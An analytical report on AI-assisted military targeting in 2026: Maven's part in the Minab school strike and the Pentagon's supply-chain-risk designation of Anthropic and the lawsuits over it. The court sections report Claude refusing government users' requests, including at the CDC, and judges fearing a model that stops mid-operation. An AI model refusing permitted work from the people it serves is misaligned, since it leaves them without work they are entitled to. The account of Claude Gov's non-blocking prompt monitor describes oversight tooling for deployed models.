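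Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI at any point in choosing the target, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because the command can't confidently rule out AI if it doesn't know whether the strike was one of those that used it.

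Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that they record whether civilians were harmed, but not what technology helped select the target. The military could record this fairly easily. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Project Maven, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. Officers could copy that label into each strike's file.

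Without such a label, researchers have to guess which strikes used AI, and wrong guesses make any difference in civilian harm look smaller. Suppose that half of all strikes use AI and that 10 per cent of those harm civilians, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. A researcher who classifies three in four strikes correctly would find rates of 12.5 and 17.5 per cent, which is half the true gap. A researcher who classifies only half of them correctly would find 15 per cent in both groups and might conclude that AI made no difference. Wrong guesses would hide an increase in harm in the same way, so the missing records make it as hard for the software's supporters to prove their case as for its critics.

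Even a yes-or-no label for AI use would be crude, because one officer may use Maven to find a truck and another only to draw it on a map. The military would also have to record each target it rejected and why. If a search of school registers leads a commander to reject a target, the software may have saved a hundred children, but there is no strike to investigate. With such records, supporters could make a much better case that these tools reduce civilian harm.

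The count of deaths is unreliable as well. Researchers who studied 228 American investigations of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria found that the military had inspected the site in only 16 per cent and interviewed civilian witnesses in about 21 per cent. The Intercept reported that US Africa Command reviewed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. By early December 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 air strikes in Somalia that year, but it had stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026).

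Researchers would also need to know why each civilian died. On 1 September 2026, an explosion killed five people at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak. In a letter to the defence secretary, members of Congress cited a Washington Post report that the US Navy had aimed six weapons at a nearby communications complex and that one missed (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026). The United States has not accepted responsibility. If the report is right, the main failure was that a weapon missed, and counting those deaths as evidence about target-selection software would be misleading.

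### How the school in Minab stayed on the target list

More is publicly known about the 28 February 2026 strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab than about any other strike involving Maven. The school stood inside the walls of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. The building had once been part of the base, but Iran fenced it off and converted it more than ten years ago, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

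In September 2026, Bloomberg investigated why the American military still took the Iranian school for part of the base, drawing on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. Two summaries of its findings largely agree. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) is from CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is from a partisan newsletter, and its headline overstates the findings, since the article lists AI as only one of several causes.

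Commercial satellite pictures would have been enough to correct the mistake. They showed new walls and separate entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times and never corrected the entry.

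Several later checks could also have caught the error. Intelligence officers are supposed to compare old target data with newer pictures, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. But Iran's navy, which the military thought it was attacking in Minab, had long been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency. Commanders may also choose to order a separate review of the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone did. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

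Civilian-harm specialists never looked at the site, partly because so few were left. The letter from Congress says Central Command's civilian-harm staff had reportedly fallen from more than ten to one. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had created in 2022 to support all the commands, shrank from more than 30 people to seven. People at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike lists were out of date, but Wes Bryant, who used to work at the center, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work on updating them.

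The large number of targets left less time for other work. The order for a large assault had come only in the last days of February, and Central Command hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It had hit 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One specialist working nonstop through the first day would have had about 86 seconds per target. Speed is only part of the explanation, because the compound in Minab had been in the records for years and someone could have checked it long before the war.

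Maven was used near the end of this chain of failures. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the military's records still described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included the school among its recommended targets for the first day. With Maven, staff prepared lists in minutes that had taken hours in earlier wars. Some of them expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't flag the school.

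### How many people died

Staff at the school heard at around 9:40 a.m. that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to collect their children. One father drove off with his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles had hit the school and its grounds.

Airwars spent months checking the identities of the dead and has named 157 people. They include 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, 26 staff members, and five parents who each lost at least one child. Airwars puts the death toll between 157 and 168. A United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children.

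Other totals are higher. Iranian state media soon settled on 168. The letter from Congress gives 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. The highest figure is 182, from Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, which cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. However, 168 may be the total number of deaths rather than the number of children.

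The 157 names are the most reliable minimum count because Airwars checked each identity. The list may be incomplete because the explosion left many remains unrecognisable, Iran shut down the internet that day, and families later feared punishment for speaking to outsiders.

### People, software, or people relying on software

Critics suspected AI within days of the strike, but Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who compile target lists before a war. The military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site on a list that went back decades. Reviewers comparing an old record with a current photograph would have had little reason for doubt unless they also compared the photograph with earlier ones. Software could have made that second comparison, but the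 sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for it.

Six months later, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old intelligence, old pictures and staff cuts. In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

These accounts are mostly compatible. People recorded the building as military and failed to correct the record. In none of the accounts did software look at a school and mistake it for a barracks. According to the later account, some staff trusted Maven to catch the mistake, which is also a human error, though one they could not have made without Maven. The early account therefore explains where the false information came from, and the later one helps explain why nobody caught it.

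Bloomberg's report weakens Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have caught the error, because an AI system was in use and passed the school on as a target. A defender can reply that nobody had set Maven up to look for that kind of mistake, which seems to be true. Software can reduce harm only if someone gives it the right task and the right data, and in Minab it apparently had neither.

CNN's sources, however, said that the databases did contain warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. Commanders and their staff may have failed separately, the commanders by ignoring the warnings and the staff by waiting for Maven to raise one. But if commanders had already decided to accept old intelligence, another warning from Maven might have made no difference.

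Nearly all of these sources are anonymous, and some may have a reason to shift the blame. An officer who approved the target might blame the software, while the company that sells it might blame the data. A log showing what Maven displayed about the site, including any warnings and who dismissed them, would settle most of the dispute.

### Palantir's answer and the missing report

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, check for anything that would disqualify the target, and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed".

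Erfan treats the new functions as an admission that Maven had a gap. They show that Palantir considered such a check feasible within months, but they don't prove it had a duty to close the gap earlier, since companies often improve a product after someone else's mistake. The information needed for the check existed in this case, because the school was visible in the 2018 pictures and the analyst had recorded the correction a year later. If Maven couldn't access the system containing the analyst's note, it would have had to find the school from the pictures or public sources.

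A check like this also creates work. Suppose, hypothetically, that it flags 5 per cent of 1,000 targets and a specialist needs two hours to resolve each case. The 50 flagged targets would take 100 hours of work, or ten hours for a team of ten. A single specialist working around the clock would need more than four days and couldn't finish before the first day's strikes, so the commander would have to postpone flagged targets or approve them unchecked.

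Outsiders can't yet judge whether the new functions address what went wrong, because the Pentagon hasn't released its findings. An officer from outside Central Command submitted them to the command in April. In May the head of the command said that the investigation was "coming to an end". In June senators tried to block Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the report (Associated Press, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

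The Pentagon reportedly wanted to wait until after the midterm elections, but no release had come to light by early December. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the military took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened. An official defended the longer delay over Minab, telling CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

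The secrecy also applies inside the military. CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved in the strike. It had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed review of imagery and intelligence that normally follows such an event. The official told CNN the investigation was meant to replace this review. In early July, American commanders were still choosing targets in Iran, most of them without access to what the investigators had learned.

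## Can a supplier limit military use by contract?

A company that sells software to a military can write limits on its use into the contract, but such a limit is only a promise by the customer. How well it works depends on what it bans, who interprets the ban, who can detect a breach and what the supplier can do about one.

Suppose a contract forbids a military from using a vehicle-recognition program to attack civilians. If officers bomb a farmer's car that they mistook for a fighter's, they will say they kept to the contract because they never meant to attack a civilian. The supplier has no intelligence of its own to dispute this. A clause against connecting the program to a weapon that fires without human approval is easier to apply, because an inspector could check the connection without knowing who was in the car.

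A supplier will struggle to enforce even a clear clause if it can't see what the customer is doing. Militaries run much of their software on classified networks, where the supplier may have no access to the logs. If the supplier learns of a breach, it can complain, sue, or, where the contract and the technology allow, end the service, as Microsoft did when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit. A supplier that sells through a larger contractor is in a weaker position because its agreement is with that contractor, which has its own reasons to keep the military happy.

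### Two bans that Anthropic could not enforce

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on 27 August, contains the fullest public account of Anthropic's terms. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of the department's work.

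The partners had agreed to a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always banned "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare".

Neither ban covers target selection with human approval. Claude could have helped rank every target in the Iran campaign without breaching either ban, as long as an officer approved each strike. The surveillance ban protects Americans, so it doesn't cover someone in another country whose phone records put them on a target list. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

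The ban on autonomous warfare also doesn't specify how carefully a person must review a recommended strike. An officer who accepts a recommendation every few seconds is still a person approving each strike, so it is unclear whether the ban covers this case. A supplier worried about automation bias would need a different clause, perhaps one that set a minimum review time or required a second source for each target.

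Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not change a model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. If an officer had used Claude to run an armed drone, the company might not have known until the press reported it.

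A supplier in that position can find out about possible breaches only by asking. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The evidence does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or its morality. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, still counted the question among his reasons for treating the company as a threat.

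### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from December until early March.

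Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain location records, shopping data and public posts, each of little use alone because nobody had time to read them. A language model could combine them into a file on every person in a city.

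Anthropic also offered some flexibility, which made matters worse. According to Michael, its leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond the usage policy. Still, a commander facing incoming missiles would have good reason to dislike a rule that required calling the company for permission.

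On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract to buy AI services. This language lets the military use a product for anything the law permits, with no further limits set by the supplier. The order applied to all the department's AI suppliers an issue that had previously been under negotiation with one company.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department or its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because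 the second implies that the department cannot do without a product that the first implies is too dangerous to use.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this meant that a company that sewed army uniforms couldn't use Claude to answer customer emails. Claude was still in Maven when the war with Iran began the following day.

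### The supply chain designations

Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws. The first, which Congress passed after a 2010 report on threats to military computer systems, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, could be used to exclude a company from all federal contracts, according to an early Lawfare analysis. The analysis identified only one earlier public use of either power.

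Congress wrote the first law to address sabotage. Its definition covers an adversary who might sabotage a system, deliberately add a harmful feature or otherwise undermine it, in order to spy on it or stop it from working. A typical case would be a foreign company that hides a way for its government to switch off a military radio.

Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He warned that the company might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's terms of service and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after signing the memo, and a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

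The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March. Either date puts the deadline at the start of September. But sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in October.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The company had an interest in a high estimate, but the July agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would have been 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. A supplier may therefore be able to give up one contract but unable to risk the rest of its business.

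### The ruling for Anthropic in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law sends challenges to a different court. Its brief to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026), distinguishes the designation at issue there, made under the 2018 law, from the one before Lin. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and struck down most of them in August.

She started with the technology. A Claude model does not change by itself after delivery, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each model before they approve it. By the summer the government had backed away from its claim about backdoors. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose reasoning people can't fully inspect. After that, only the government's lack of trust in Anthropic set the company apart.

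Lin then asked whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

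Lin relied largely on officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had cited the company's public statements in his memo as a reason for distrust. Anthropic had kept its two bans for two years. During that time, the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement reached the press.

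The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Hegseth's ultimatum gives this some support, because he issued it two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to a contract term. He would presumably have dropped the threat if Anthropic had accepted the clause. Lin pointed to a later court filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. The filing undermines the government's explanation, but it is weak evidence of what Hegseth intended in February.

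The breadth of the punishment is better evidence for Lin's view. The Pentagon could have protected its own systems by no longer buying Claude. It did not need to forbid its suppliers from using Claude in unrelated work, and the law did not give Hegseth the power to do so.

Lin also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting, that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the record did not show that officials had considered any. She rejected one claim, that the president's order had violated the separation of powers.

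None of this made the two bans binding on the Pentagon. According to MeriTalk, Lin permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Her ruling protects a company's right to refuse a contract term without punishment, but the company can still lose the customer.

### The ruling for the Pentagon in Washington

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*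 that the Pentagon reviewed the designation and upheld it in early June.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority treated Anthropic's influence over Claude's behaviour as a security risk, for reasons summarised in Stanciuc (2026), *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks the company doesn't want it to do, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation abroad. The judges concluded that the Pentagon had "ample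 support" for seeing a risk in keeping Claude in its systems.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas describing the danger as AI models "shutting down unexpectedly and thus causing important military operations to fail". At the hearing in May, he and Rao had stressed how unpredictable the models are. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

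This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being able to control a model after delivery, because a company shapes a model's behaviour during training. The buyer can't find every refusal by testing. Even if Claude answers all 10,000 prompts in a test, it may still refuse an officer's prompt that nobody thought to try, perhaps in the middle of an attack. Lin's finding that Anthropic can't access a delivered model addresses the fear of remote sabotage, but not the risk of an unexpected refusal.

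The evidence that it had happened with Claude is weaker. In California, the government repeatedly raised an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model. Claude refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Claude Gov exists partly to avoid such refusals. Every supplier also trains its models to refuse some requests, so the risk can't by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

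Changing the contract wouldn't remove the risk either. If Anthropic had accepted "any lawful use" on 27 February, the same Claude would have stayed on the same computers. The clause would have determined what officers were allowed to ask without changing the model's trained behaviour. The majority's reasoning therefore gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude a supplier that has accepted all its terms.

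On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Above all, it thought the president and the defence secretary, not judges, had to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

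Henderson disagreed over whether Anthropic fits the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk at all. She had already called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Her objection is strong whatever one thinks of Anthropic's terms. A supplier that states its limits in a contract is very different from a saboteur, who depends on the customer not knowing. If openly refusing a use counts as a supply chain risk, the government can apply the label to almost any supplier that negotiates.

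CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) takes a similar view. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, says the decision widens what counts as a risk and makes contractors' position less certain.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws and partly different orders. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including Maven, and out of the work its contractors do for it. Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott.

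### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing "en banc", by the full court instead of a three-judge panel. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind.

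The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing could end in the same result.

Congress could settle the question sooner. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in July a defence bill for the following year contained language that would bar the government from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Such a law would protect a company that refused the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon could still buy from another company that accepted them.

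### What the other suppliers' terms would forbid

Hegseth's January order applies to any contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and xAI face the same demand as Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. By September officers were using OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok for work previously done with Claude.

An "any lawful use" clause forbids unlawful use. On a plain reading, that includes some uses that Anthropic's two bans do not cover.

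| Use of the model | Anthropic's two bans alone | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking targets for officers to approve | Allowed | Allowed if the attacks are lawful |
| Running a drone that selects and attacks people by itself | Forbidden | Allowed wherever the law permits it |
| Combining purchased data to track millions of Americans | Forbidden | Allowed wherever the law permits it |
| Planning a deliberate attack on a working hospital | Not covered | Forbidden |

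A clause requiring the military to use the tool lawfully adds little in practice, because the law already binds the military and the military's own lawyers are the first to interpret it. To show that a strike was unlawful, a supplier would have to prove what the commander knew and expected at the time. For a strike like the one in Minab, that evidence is in files the Pentagon has not released.

What the clause permits also changes when the law changes. If Congress passed a statute allowing a new kind of surveillance, the Pentagon could use the supplier's model for it the next day, under a contract signed years earlier. A ban on a specific use stays the same until both sides agree to change it, which is why Anthropic wanted one and the Pentagon didn't.

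OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic, and the two parties reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" in addition to the clause. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called this layer "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, so his verdict needs some caution. A safety layer is usually software that screens a model's inputs or outputs, so it can block uses that a contract can only forbid. Its value depends on what it screens for and whether the customer can switch it off. If it blocks only requests to fire without human approval, it will still allow the model to produce target lists for a person to approve.

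The September ruling gives suppliers that want to avoid Anthropic's fate a reason to prefer limits they can't enforce. The majority worried about a model that stops working when a soldier needs it. Unlike a written promise, a safety layer that blocks military requests creates that danger.

A group of OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic before the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity. In California, 38 people from major AI companies also supported it, telling Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

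Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic had banned both uses. If Parnell was right, accepting the bans would have changed little for the Pentagon at the time, and Anthropic risked billions of dollars to prevent things that nobody was planning. The two sides were bargaining over who would decide whether to allow these uses if the Pentagon's plans changed.

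### Elected governments and private consciences

The government's case starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. People who approve of Anthropic's bans might object to those of a supplier with opposite views. Its owner might think that helping Ukraine is wrong, for example, and bar officers by contract from using its model to find Russian missile launchers. If Anthropic may override a lawful order on grounds of conscience, it is hard to say why this supplier may not.

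There is also the practical argument that a commander needs to know before an operation what the tools will do. If ten suppliers each had their own list of bans, staff would have to check every plan against all ten, and one company's reading of a vague phrase could hold up the others. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier of essential software takes the contract and "reserves control over lawful military uses".

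The supplier's case starts from the difference between refusing to sell and giving orders. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic could decline to provide the part it made, but it couldn't stop the military from building an autonomous weapon. A free country normally lets people turn down work they think is wrong, and an elected government can ask Congress for a law if it needs to compel them. The government already has the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use but didn't.

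A supplier may also know better than its customer where its product fails. Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing military expertise. Similarly, an aircraft maker states a maximum speed, and pilots don't consider that a veto over the mission. This argument supports the ban on autonomous warfare better than the one on surveillance, where Anthropic feared partly that Claude would work too well. It also supports a ban only while the weakness lasts, so a supplier that relies on it should say which test results would lead it to lift the ban.

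A government can decide how it fights and a company can decide what it sells, as long as each can find someone else to deal with, so the two principles conflict less than the dispute suggests. Hegseth's remark about his many other suppliers therefore supports Anthropic's position, since a company that is easy to replace cannot block what the military does. This would change if only one model could do the work, or if every supplier insisted on the same bans, because suppliers that refused to sell would then in effect be deciding how the country fights.

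The Pentagon can avoid that kind of dependence without punishing anyone. It can keep several suppliers, or pay for the right to modify a model itself, though *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring such rights as conflicted. It can also decline any contract with restrictions it dislikes. That same right to choose allows it to exclude Claude from the weapons software that contractors deliver, but not to forbid those contractors to use Claude for their payroll.

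A single supplier's refusal does little to protect people near a target, because the military can replace the supplier. After Google left Project Maven in 2018, Palantir built the platform. When Anthropic kept its two bans in 2026, other companies' models took over the work. A contract could change how a military chooses targets only if several suppliers insisted on the same term and that term concerned targets, which neither of Anthropic's bans did.

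## Can a builder keep control after delivery?

A contract can forbid misuse, but a builder needs some technical control over the product to prevent it. How much control the builder keeps depends mainly on how it delivers the product. The table ranks five forms of delivery from the most control to the least.

| Form of delivery | What the builder can see | What the builder can change or switch off |
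|---|---|---|
| Hosted service on the builder's own computers | Accounts, bills and amount of use; the content only if its promises to customers allow | Almost everything, at any time |
| Hosted service on a classified network | Usually only what the customer shares | Future versions, if the customer accepts them |
| Software installed on the customer's machines | Little or nothing | Updates and licence renewals |
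| Hardware | The first buyer | Spare parts and future deliveries |
| Published code or model weights | Download counts at most | Nothing that someone has already copied |

Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks belongs in the second row, because Anthropic could not read officers' prompts or shut the model down. A builder can stop updating installed software, but the old version will still recognise trucks as well as it did before. Hardware also remains usable after a supplier stops selling it. The Saudi-led coalition kept bombing Yemen with stored munitions after American sales had stopped.

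Some products combine equipment that the user keeps with a service that the company runs. Users connect to Starlink, the satellite internet service from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, through a terminal. The terminal is useless without the satellites, so SpaceX has about as much control as the host of a cloud service.

### What Microsoft found and switched off

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) says the unit had concluded that its own computers could not hold a whole population's calls. Intelligence sources said officers used the recordings to prepare air strikes and identify targets in Gaza (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones*,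 2026).

Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once, and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds. The finding therefore left out much of the military's computing.

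After the Guardian report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The firm found evidence for parts of the report, including that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for one unit. It acted under its ban on mass surveillance of civilians, so it did not have to decide whether any air strike had been unlawful.

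In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that investigators had used only the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and had not opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised customers privacy. Such records can show how much storage a customer has rented, but not whether the files contain phone calls or satellite pictures. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

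Cloud hosts have good reason to promise not to read customers' files, since few hospitals or newspapers would use a cloud whose owner did. But the promise means a host may learn of misuse only when someone inside the customer's organisation talks to a journalist.

The recordings had apparently gone before Microsoft acted. They took up as much as 8,000 terabytes, according to a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Sources said the unit moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to put them on Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment, so the destination is unconfirmed.

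Microsoft announced the cut-off 50 days after the story appeared. Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data beforehand and that the cut-off had done "no damage" to their operations. They had an obvious reason to play down any loss, but seven weeks also gave them plenty of time to prepare.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the findings unchanged and listed five improvements, including an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and a stricter review before the company signs national security contracts. Reviewing contracts before signing may achieve more than cutting off service faster, because a customer that Microsoft turns away never builds its system on Azure.

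The Israeli business newspaper Globes, cited by The Decoder, reports that defence units have since moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Those companies had agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. The ministry still uses Office and Windows. Berger asks whether a company that objects to a surveillance programme should worry about those products too, since an analyst could keep a list of targets in Excel.

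### Where Starlink works

SpaceX can decide where a terminal connects, how fast it can move while connected, and which terminals connect at all. It has used all three controls in the war in Ukraine.

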